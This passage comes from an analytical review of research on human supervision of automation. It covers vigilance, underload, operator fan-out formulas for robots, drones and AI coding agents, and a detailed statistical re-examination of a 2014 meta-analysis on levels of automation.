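That research goes back to studies of radar operators during the Second World War. Participants typically watch a display for a long time and respond to occasional signals. As the session goes on, they detect fewer signals or react more slowly. This *vigilance decrement* usually appears within 20 to 30 minutes, and in some conditions within 5. It is one of the most reliable findings about attention, but it does not quite justify Bainbridge's word "impossible", because a person who catches 90% of the signals at first and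 75% half an hour later is still useful.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed evidence that vigilance tasks are mentally demanding. Psychologists used to attribute the vigilance decrement to boredom, presuming that people became less alert because the task seemed to require hardly any effort. But people rate the workload of these tasks as high, and they become less engaged and more distressed while doing them, especially when the task is harder. Changes in blood flow in the brain also accompany the decline in detection. Grier and colleagues (2003) also attributed failures of vigilance to a shortage of mental resources rather than low alertness.

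On this account, watching for a signal uses up mental resources faster than a person can replace them, because the person must constantly decide whether each event is a signal without knowing when the next one will come. A driver who lets the car steer may exchange a well-practised activity for one that is physically easier but mentally harder.

The boredom explanation still has defenders. In *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) treat two competing explanations as still open. Attention may lapse because the task offers too little to do, or because people become unable to sustain the effort. Helton and Russell (2015) also contrast an "under-load" model with an "over-load" one, and add that the over-load model concerns particular mental resources, not a general store of willpower that runs out.

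The evidence that monitoring takes effort is not conclusive, because bored people may also give high workload ratings, and blood flow might change either because people run out of capacity or because they stop trying. If people monitoring automation are exhausted, they need rest and an extra task would harm them, but the extra task might help if they are bored. In either case, designers cannot count time spent monitoring as rest.

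### Too little to do

Mark Young and Neville Stanton have studied the opposite danger, *underload*, in which a job demands so little that performance suffers. They point out that in many jobs the workload is excessive only in exceptional circumstances. In those jobs, automation mostly removes demands that people could handle well.

Young and Stanton propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when demand is low, an idea they call *malleable attentional resources theory*. This would explain why underload can do harm. In the usual theory, people have a fixed amount of attention, so an underloaded driver would have plenty to spare in an emergency.

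Suppose a driver's full capacity is 100 units. Driving by hand takes 60, supervising an automated car takes 20, and handling a sudden failure takes 70. If capacity is fixed, the supervising driver can handle the failure. But if capacity has shrunk to 50 during the quiet period, the driver cannot, even though they could have handled the same failure while driving by hand. The theory holds only if capacity recovers more slowly than the emergency develops.

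The theory fits some of the evidence. In *Automotive automation*, Young and Stanton (1997) reported early results from a driving simulator. Automation reduced workload, and a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively regain control when it failed. Young and Stanton later ran a series of experiments on the theory. According to *I thought you were driving!*, a book chapter on the last experiment, the earlier ones showed that capacity shrinks in line with workload. The last one compared how learners and experienced drivers responded to a failure.

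*Automation and mental workload*, a European Union Agency for Railways briefing by Young, describes two incidents on the London Underground in 2018 that also look like underload. Both trains drove themselves between stations, while an operator in the cab started them, monitored them and worked the doors. At Notting Hill Gate, an operator set off without noticing a passenger caught in the doors, and the train dragged her along the platform and about 15 metres into the tunnel. Seven months later, a train left Finchley Road with ten doorways open and about 30 passengers on board, and ran for 56 seconds at up to 62 km/h. After a long quiet stretch, a door fault had suddenly given its operator a lot to do, and the operator bypassed the safety device that keeps a train from leaving with its doors open.

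None of this establishes that capacity shrinks. Drivers may fail to regain control because they have lost track of the traffic, because they trust the system, or because switching from watching to steering takes time. Young and Stanton mention several such explanations from other researchers but look for a more general factor. Accident investigators have to infer a person's mental state afterwards. Habit could explain the Notting Hill Gate case as well as reduced capacity could, since the operator had repeated the same actions at station after station. Young is also an inspector at the branch that investigated both incidents, so the theory and this reading of the cases are not independent. A convincing test would need to show that underloaded people achieve less with the same amount of attention, not merely that they pay less attention.

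If monitoring is hard mental work, as vigilance research suggests, then people who monitor are not underloaded. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a job with few events can place low demands on a person and still take high effort. According to the European Union Agency for Railways briefing, monitoring creates a high workload for an operator who stays vigilant, while one who becomes less attentive may reduce the load but then perform worse in an emergency. Two operators doing the same job could therefore disagree about whether automation had made it easier.

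### The same work with AI agents

Bainbridge wrote about plants whose controllers followed fixed rules. An AI agent can choose its own steps, and its output may have no single correct version to compare it with. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this makes the old problems worse. This is a position paper based on other people's research, so it is better evidence about what the work involves than about how long it takes.

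All five jobs reappear when people use AI agents. Users describe what they want, then watch a stream of plans, reasoning and tool calls that arrives faster than they can meaningfully review it. Bainbridge had recommended that a computer under human supervision make decisions at a pace and by methods the supervisor can follow. The agent also interrupts them with requests for approval. To judge a request properly, users must remember the goal, what the agent has done and what it plans to do next. After many requests, they may stop paying attention to what they approve.

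Checking is demanding enough that people look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but can miss errors. Developers also find it harder to repair code or take over from an agent when they have not written the code themselves, because they are less familiar with it, and even simple problems can be hard to fix. People who use agents while still learning a trade may never acquire the skill to step in, as Bainbridge feared for the second generation of plant operators.

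People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. Users may still adapt to this different kind of work by learning which actions deserve a close look, but experiments would have to test how well they then catch errors.

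Even if agents make fewer mistakes, people may still have to check their work. In the clerk's case, cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% lowers the average time per item from 17 minutes to 12.5. Nearly all of the repair work disappears, but the 8 minutes of checking remain and now make up 64% of the total. If a missed error still added 120 minutes of work, skipping the check would be sensible, because each item would take only 6.4 minutes on average. But an agent that can delete files or move money can make much more serious mistakes. If a missed error adds 1,200 minutes, skipping the check results in an average of 28 minutes per item, just as it did before the agent improved. The person then has to keep checking to find the one bad item in fifty.

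## Supervising several machines or AI agents at once

When a machine needs less attention, its user often starts running a second one. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several AI coding agents at once. The developers had typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first to finish, and they most commonly ran three. One developer who ran five or six was nearly always answering their questions or redirecting them, and compared it to "doing full-time coding again". Each agent had reduced the work on its own task, but the developer was as busy as before.

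*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) described a trend towards using the time freed by autonomous robots to manage more robots. Sometimes that is the purpose of the automation. The US military's Predator drone needed a crew of two, but the military wanted one person to control several drones. Whether automation reduces that person's workload then depends on how many machines they have to run.

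### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses two quantities to estimate how many machines one person can run. *Neglect time* is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes before it gets stuck, and an operator needs 2 minutes to free it. While it runs, the operator has 10 minutes for other robots, which is enough to help five of them. Counting the original robot, that makes six:

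number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1 = (10 ÷ 2) + 1 = 6

Researchers call this number the *fan-out*. With the same figures, each robot takes up 2 of every 12 minutes, or one sixth of the operator's time. An operator is therefore free 83% of the time with one robot and never free with six. The formula gives the number of robots that fills all of the operator's time, so a comfortable number would be lower.

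Making machines run longer unattended should raise the fan-out, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that it may also lengthen each interaction. In their hypothetical example, a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing those instructions could take so much effort that the operator gains nothing.

Something similar can happen when a person returns to a machine that has done a lot since they last checked it. Suppose neglect time doubles to 20 minutes, but interaction time grows from 2 minutes to 8 because the operator has to work out what the robot has been doing. The fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. Each robot needs help about twice an hour instead of five times, but takes up 17 minutes of the operator's hour instead of 10. Interaction time could grow to at most 4 minutes without reducing the fan-out below 6.

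Neglect time is also a poor measure of autonomy by itself. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it is no more capable. Neglect time depends on the user too, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

Olsen and Goodrich divide each interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving it instructions. They suspected that understanding the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. Software can help with choosing, for example by sending the operator to whichever robot has made the least progress. But it may keep sending the operator to a robot with a broken wheel that they should abandon. An operator who doesn't know why the software picked a robot may also take longer to understand its situation.

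### Waiting for the operator

A machine that needs help doesn't always get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting to the formula. A machine may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed the problem. The formula becomes:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

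If the delivery robots wait 3 minutes on average, the operator can run only three of them.

| Delivery robots | Neglect time (min) | Interaction time (min) | Waiting time (min) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| With waiting | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Longer neglect, slower interaction | 20 | 8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Longer neglect, slower interaction, with waiting | 20 | 8 | 3 | 2.8 |

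Interaction time here includes the time an operator needs to recover the context. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure that time separately because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its problem.

Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, which is what the formula is supposed to estimate. A single machine never queues, and queues get longer as the operator takes on more machines. A waiting time measured with four machines is therefore a poor guide to the waiting time with ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit.

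Their formula also applies only to machines that are alike and work independently, but coding agents often interfere with each other's work. One developer Long and colleagues interviewed found that reconciling agents' overlapping work on the same code took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

Even the upper limit may be too high for good work. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the original example, where each robot takes a sixth of the operator's time, that would mean four robots instead of six. Operators need some slack because problems arrive at irregular intervals, and a fully occupied operator can't handle two at once. The 70% figure is only a rough guide, though, since a minute of routine clicking counts the same as a minute of difficult diagnosis.

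### Experiments with drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting times in a simulation where one person supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones followed a plan, and the operator changed their routes when something unexpected happened. Twelve people took part, most of them with military or flying experience, and three used each of four versions of the software:

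- The manual version listed the schedule in a table.
- The passive version showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- The active version also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them.
- The "superactive" version made no suggestions, but armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Each person did one 30-minute session with seven changes of plan and another with 13. Operators dealt with problems faster in the active and superactive versions. But problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63% of the time drones spent waiting or receiving help in the easier session, and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the estimated number of drones per person fell by between 36% and 67%. It fell by 36% even in the superactive version, which should have left operators with the least to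 do.

The active version's suggestions seem to have backfired. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing, so several difficult problems piled up late in the session. Their drones queued as long as those of people who had only the table. Following a suggestion removed one conflict but sometimes created another. But with only three people per version, one person's habits could have produced much of this difference. The time lost to unnoticed problems did not differ significantly across the four versions.

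Earlier experiments by Heath Ruff and colleagues, published in 2002 and 2004, seem instead to favor approval over vetoes. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews these experiments, in which people controlled up to four simulated drones. Operators performed better when the computer needed their approval than when it acted unless they objected. They also reported better situation awareness and more trust. When the automation became less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose.

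The results may be compatible, because the superactive version only carried out actions that met fixed rules, on targets already in the plan. A veto saves work when the computer's decisions are nearly always right, whereas approval keeps the operator informed but sends them more requests. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that approval could overwhelm an operator supervising many drones, and that a veto makes automation bias more likely.

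Checking can also use up the time that automation saves. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a US Air Force experiment in which people planned routes for one drone or three, at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time verifying the suggestions of an imperfect aid. More automation therefore does not always reduce work on the automated task itself.

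In a later experiment, people first assigned new jobs to drones and then rerouted them, with the automation set low or high for each step. On average, they finished both steps faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Participants reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and harder tasks, and similar levels again gave better performance. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the worse performance with mismatched levels to operators losing track of which parts the computer was handling. Automating one step of a job may therefore slow down the neighbouring step.

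Software can also create work by updating its plans too often. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart tested three rates of replanning for a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. They found that rapid replanning can raise the operator's workload and make the whole system perform worse.

Autonomy can still increase the number of machines one person can run. In the studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, operators managed up to 12 missiles that flew and navigated themselves, and the estimate for drones attacking air defences was five. For operators who handled both navigation and onboard equipment, the researchers thought two drones might be possible if the automation was reliable. The reviewers caution that the numbers are hard to compare because "control" meant something different in each study. They also do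 not determine whether someone with 12 missiles works less hard than someone with two drones.

### Running several AI agents

Neglect time is harder to use with AI agents, because people often can't tell how long an agent will run. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes short, unpredictable waits in which users are involuntarily idle. A programmer who doesn't know if an agent will need 20 seconds or 10 minutes can't easily start anything else.

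Agents can also keep running without making meaningful progress, which accounted for 15.4% of the user-reported failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). Another 4.5% involved agents that stopped before finishing. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. Both problems add waiting time, because the user first has to notice that an agent that looks busy is stuck, or that one that has stopped isn't done.

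All 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues said that coordinating and monitoring their agents added work. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the events that needed an immediate response. Some discovered only by chance that an agent had been waiting for an answer. This matches the drone simulation, where unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues did.

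Long and colleagues then built a tool to reduce this work. It plans which jobs can run at the same time and shows on one screen which agents need attention. They tested it on 16 people from inside the company, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each person had 20 minutes to complete six programming jobs with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar jobs without it.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
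|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Neither people's feeling of control nor their sense of how well their interventions had redirected the agents changed by a statistically significant amount. In terms of the formula, the tool seems to have cut the time people needed to notice a problem but did not make them feel more capable of solving it.

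The experiment probably makes running several agents look easier than it is, because participants didn't have to review or merge the code. That work would lengthen each interaction and lower the number of agents a person could run. The researchers were also testing their own tool on their own company's staff, and participants may have run more agents because the tool suggested it. The effort ratings cover only tracking, so total workload could have stayed the same or risen while people completed more jobs.

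### The "brain fry" survey

Boston Consulting Group researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, covering a wider range of jobs. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it. The question described the fatigue as a result of excessive AI use, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause.

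According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than workers whose jobs involved little. Self-rated productivity rose as people went from using one AI tool to three, but fell with a fourth.

The consultancy surveyed people about themselves at a single point in time, so its survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired. Bedard told Axios that the team had seen the problem in people regarded as high performers, who may take on more work of every kind.

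It is also unclear how closely the figures relate to running several agents. ITPro describes oversight as directly supervising AI agents. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, instead gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight, and an agent doing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. By this description, a person could do a lot of oversight with a single chatbot. The number of tools doesn't show how many agents someone runs either, since a person can run five agents in one tool.

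A study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covered eight months, but only one US technology firm with 200 people. Rogelberg reports that AI tools there could increase employees' workload, and that people processed more information and kept work less separate from the rest of their lives. This fits the idea that people fill the time AI saves with more work.

The Boston Consulting Group survey also found that workers who used AI to take over routine or repetitive tasks reported less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue. Bedard and colleagues explain that burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional distress, while mental fatigue comes from overusing attention and working memory. Someone who hands dull paperwork to AI and then spends the day overseeing several agents could therefore be less burnt out but more mentally tired.

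## Laboratory experiments that compare more and less automation

Outside the laboratory, a more automated system usually comes with other changes. For example, the developers who ran several coding agents also took on more jobs, so we can learn little from how busy they were about how an agent changes the work on a single job. In an experiment, researchers can keep the task the same, change only how much of it the computer does, and make the computer fail when they choose. Balfe notes in *Impact of automation* that even then, the benefits of automation have often been less clear-cut than might be expected.

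### Ten ways to share one task

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) had already described in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They received a reward for each box they eliminated, nothing for one they only partly eliminated, and a penalty for each one that reached the centre. They could never eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

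The ten levels differ in who generates the options, who selects one and who carries it out.

| Level | Generating | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
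| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Levels 9 and 10 differ only in monitoring, which the person still shares at level 9.

The students did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the students had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the students about the state of the task to test their situation awareness.

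While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer only helped carry out their decisions. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated the options jointly. Who selected the option made no significant difference. However, manual control was worst and levels 7 and 8 were best when performance was measured by how many boxes reached the centre.

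When the automation failed, students took longest to regain control, and then dealt with fewer boxes, if they had been working at level 3 or level 8. Both levels let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process, and Kaber and Endsley thought that planning ahead had drawn the students' attention away from what was happening at the time. Level 3, which is near the bottom of the scale, was therefore among the best levels when the automation worked and among the worst when it failed. The trade-off between routine and return-to-manual performance did not grow steadily with the degree of automation.

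Situation awareness also departed from the expected pattern. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer helped select an option or selected it alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who had to make the selection themselves had less time to look at the boxes. Endsley and Kaber also report lower workload in this experiment when the computer took over the selecting.

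### Adding a second task

Kaber and Endsley published another experiment in 2004, which Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe. Thirty people again did a dynamic control task, and this time also monitored a gauge. The researchers used only five of the ten levels: batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation. They also varied how much of each trial was automated, from none to all, with manual control for the rest.

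The level of automation affected situation awareness and performance on the main task. It had little effect on workload or the gauge task, which both depended mainly on how long the automation was on. Batch processing gave the best performance overall, but not when the automation ran for the whole trial.

In the first experiment, people had no other task on which to use any capacity that the automation freed. In the second, they could use it on the gauge, and that effort might have hidden a reduction in the load of the main task. The second experiment also had less chance of detecting a difference between levels, because it covered fewer of them and left out level 2, which involves a lot of manual work. On this evidence, neither experiment found that workload rose as the computer did more.

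### Pooling 18 experiments

A single experiment of this size can easily miss or exaggerate an effect. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested the lumberjack effect, the proposed trade-off between routine performance and performance after a return to manual control, and also examined workload and situation awareness.

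They first ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual control ranked 0. Then they ranked the same systems by outcome, for example by how high people rated their workload. Two systems tied on outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

The next step was to calculate how closely the two rankings agreed, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. It compares every pair of systems in an experiment. A pair agrees if the more automated system also ranks higher on the outcome, and disagrees if it ranks lower. With the usual adjustment for ties, the formula is:

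tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in outcome)

Suppose an experiment finds significantly lower workload with high automation than with low or medium automation, and no significant difference between low and medium. Of the three pairs of levels, two show lower workload at the higher level of automation and one is tied, so tau is −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82. If workload had fallen significantly at both steps, tau would be −1.

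Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome and used a t test to check whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted. The last column in the table is this report's recalculation from the taus they printed for the individual experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau | t | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 4.03 | 0.0005 | under 0.001 |
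| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | −2.18 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 2.02 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | −1.28 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −1.81 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

The p value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

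The clearest result is for routine performance, which improved with the degree of automation in 12 of the 16 experiments, showed no relation in three and got worse in one. Return-to-manual performance fell in five of nine experiments. These findings are the main evidence for the lumberjack effect, which Onnasch and colleagues considered fairly conclusively confirmed. That seems right for the improvement in routine performance, but the evidence for the decline in return-to-manual performance comes from only nine experiments, four of which did not find it.

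The situation awareness result is borderline. It is based on both direct tests of what people knew and errors such as following wrong advice or missing a problem because the automation gave no alert. Some of the apparent loss of awareness could therefore be automation bias.

One robot-arm experiment showed a clear trade-off, with the best possible tau for routine performance (+1) and the worst possible for situation awareness (−1). Workload also fell, with the lowest possible tau (−1). The experiment was unpublished when Onnasch and colleagues used it, and appears to be the study of simulated arm control later published as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*.

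### The workload result recalculated

For rated workload, six of the 12 taus are negative, four are zero and two are positive. The values are 0.804, 0, −0.598, −0.775, −1, 0, −0.913, 0, 0, −1, −0.333 and 0.913. Their mean is −0.242 and their standard deviation is 0.652, so:

t = −0.242 ÷ (0.652 ÷ √12) = −1.28

With 12 experiments, the test has 11 degrees of freedom, so a t of −1.28 gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11. The paper has the same t but a p of 0.056, which its text rounds to 0.05. The printed p is almost exactly half the correct one, so somebody may have halved a p that was already one-tailed. The t also does not reach the critical value of −1.363 listed for this test in the paper's own table.

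The difference matters because 0.056 narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, whereas 0.11 is weak evidence. Onnasch and colleagues called the workload trend weak and asked for more research, but they also listed reduced workload among the benefits of more automation, which the printed data do not establish.

Secondary tasks offer some independent support, because people did better on them when the main task was more automated. The mean tau was +0.29, although the paper's text misprints it as +0.03. But the whole effect comes from three experiments, and the other five found no relation. Only three experiments have data for when the automation failed, and they found no effect on the secondary task.

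Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction as evidence. These tests are defensible for the lumberjack effect, since they had predicted that routine performance would rise and return-to-manual performance would fall. They are harder to defend for workload, because there are good reasons to think automation could also increase it. With two-tailed tests, all the p values double, and only the result for routine performance stays below 0.05.

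### Two doubtful values

The largest problem with the workload average may be the value for Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment. Onnasch and colleagues coded it as +0.804, meaning that workload rose strongly with the degree of automation. But Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected the option, which it did at the highest levels.

These two statements are very hard to reconcile. If workload was lower at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at each of the other six, tau could not be above zero, whatever the order within each group. If it was lower only at levels 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selected alone, the maximum tau is 0.07. A sign error seems the most likely explanation, especially as the meta-analysis reports a positive tau for situation awareness in the same experiment, which fits Endsley and Kaber's summary. The error is not certain, though, because that summary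 contains no workload figures.

The value for the 2004 experiment is also open to question. Onnasch and colleagues coded it as −0.598, a fairly strong fall in workload, but Kaber's dissertation reports that the level of automation had little influence. Onnasch and colleagues may have used only the trials in which the automation stayed on throughout, a reasonable choice for comparing fixed levels. If so, the two results measure slightly different things.

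The result of the whole test depends on how one treats these two experiments:

| Values used | Mean tau | t | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | −0.24 | −1.28 | 0.11 |
| Sign of the 1999 value reversed | −0.38 | −2.25 | 0.02 |
| 2004 value set to zero | −0.19 | −1.03 | 0.16 |
| Both changes | −0.33 | −1.93 | 0.04 |

The printed values give a weaker result than the paper reports when p is calculated correctly, but correcting the values themselves may strengthen it. If the sign of the 1999 value is wrong, seven of the 12 experiments found that workload fell and only one found that it rose, which would moderately support the first assumption under laboratory conditions. Anyone citing the meta-analysis for or against the assumption should first check the 1999 value against the original workload ratings.

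### Is there a boundary between analysing and choosing?

Onnasch and colleagues also suggested a more specific rule for designers, that the harm from automation failures grows sharply once a system goes beyond analysing information to choosing or recommending actions. By this rule, the failure of a program that only diagnoses patients would do much less harm than the failure of one that also picks the treatment.

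The proposed explanation is that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A physician who chooses each treatment has a more up-to-date understanding of the patient than one who only accepts recommendations, and so is better able to carry on when the software fails.

The test of this idea used the six experiments that compared systems on either side of the boundary. Their average tau for return-to-manual performance was −0.90, against −0.34 in the full set. But only two of the six measured it, with taus of −0.816 and −1. The other seven experiments that measured it averaged −0.17.

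The two experiments are also closely related, because Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both and both tested automated decision aids. One experiment studied sleep-deprived people, who might find it particularly hard to take over. Two similar experiments from one laboratory can suggest a boundary, but they can't show that it exists in aviation, medicine or programming.

The choice of experiments is also debatable. The 1999 experiment passes from human to computer selection between levels 5 and 8, but it isn't one of the six. Its tau for return-to-manual performance was 0.025, practically zero. Onnasch and colleagues could fairly defend excluding it because its levels don't follow the order of the four-stage model, since the computer already carries out actions at level 3 but takes part in selecting them only at level 6. Excluding it for that reason, however, means that the evidence for the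 boundary comes from a narrow group of systems.

The paper gives the average for routine performance across the six experiments as +0.68, but the values in its table average +0.74. This discrepancy is less of a concern because both figures are higher than the +0.51 for the full set.

Onnasch and colleagues advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over. They rejected the simpler advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no point below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. The first recommendation may well be sound, but nine experiments with mixed results are too little evidence to rule out a safe middle level.

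### What the ranks leave out

Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because the original papers seldom reported effect sizes, and a conventional meta-analysis would have had to exclude many of those papers. However, ranks discard most of the information in an experiment.

Most obviously, tau leaves out the size of the differences. A significant drop in workload gives an experiment a tau of −1 whether the drop is 3 points on the NASA-TLX or 30. An average tau of −0.24 therefore doesn't mean that workload fell by 24%, or by any particular amount.

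Coding by significance also treats a failure to find an effect as evidence of no effect. Suppose one study tests 12 people and another tests 120, and automation lowers workload by 10 points in both. The first may get a zero because its result is too uncertain, while the second gets −1. Four of the 12 workload values are zeros, and some may come from studies that were too small to detect an effect. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the trends for this reason. In the average, an experiment with 12 people also counts as much as one with 120, although it is much less precise.

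The manual conditions cause a subtler problem. Suppose an experiment compares manual work, low automation and high automation, and both automated conditions lower workload by the same amount. Tau is −0.82, as in the earlier example where only high automation helped. A strong tau can therefore come entirely from the difference between some automation and none. It doesn't show whether *more* automation reduces workload further, which is the relevant question for a team deciding whether to let its coding agent act without approval.

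Tau can also miss effects that don't consistently rise or fall as automation increases. In the 1999 experiment, recovery from failures was significantly worse after levels 3 and 8 than after others, yet the tau was close to zero because one of these levels is low and the other high.

The ranking of the systems is also not always as clear as the method requires. Onnasch and colleagues state that none of their experiments compared a higher level at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later one. But in the 1999 experiment, moving from level 3 to level 4 gives the computer a part in generating options and returns some of the work of carrying them out to the person. The three postulates don't determine which of these two levels is more automated. This affects only a few of the 45 pairs of levels, so it can't have changed the tau much.

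Finally, the t test assumes that the experiments are independent. Eight of the 12 workload values come from papers with Kaber, Endsley or Manzey among the authors. Research groups tend to reuse their simulations, questionnaires and ways of dividing a task, so the 12 experiments may provide fewer than 12 independent pieces of evidence.

The participants were also mostly students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise, the number of tasks or the design of the display changed the trade-off, but with so few experiments in each group, they could have missed such differences. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict how operators of any reasonably complex system will perform. The dispute depends largely on studies of experts in control rooms.

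### Experiments outside the meta-analysis

Experiments that the meta-analysis did not include suggest that the benefits and drawbacks of automation depend heavily on the task. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested 12 professional pilots in a flight simulation. They had to track a target, monitor the system and attack targets, which meant identifying the target, selecting a weapon and releasing it. The computer did none, part or all of the attacking, while the pilots always did the tracking and monitoring by hand. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer did part of the attacking than when it did all of it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more automation simply freed more capacity.

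This could mean that full automation leaves people less alert, or that they spend some of the freed capacity watching what the computer does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but either would keep a lighter main task from leading to better performance on the others. That weakens the case for treating secondary-task results as a direct measure of how much work automation has removed.

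Automation looked more beneficial in a study of spacecraft docking. *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2019) compared manual docking with automation-aided docking. Automation predicted lower workload (−0.576) and higher situation awareness (+0.503), and both predicted better docking. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives about 0.34 for workload and 0.18 for situation awareness, so most of the estimated benefit came from lower workload. However, Du and colleagues concluded that automation can impair several aspects of how highly experienced operators function. The study compared some automation with none, so it doesn't show whether adding more would help.

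The most direct test of the lumberjack effect since the meta-analysis is a 2020 study by Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues. Students in a simulated submarine task tracked the position and behaviour of other vessels. Low automation helped them gather and analyse information, and high automation recommended decisions. Late in the task, the researchers either removed the automation without warning or had it give wrong advice.

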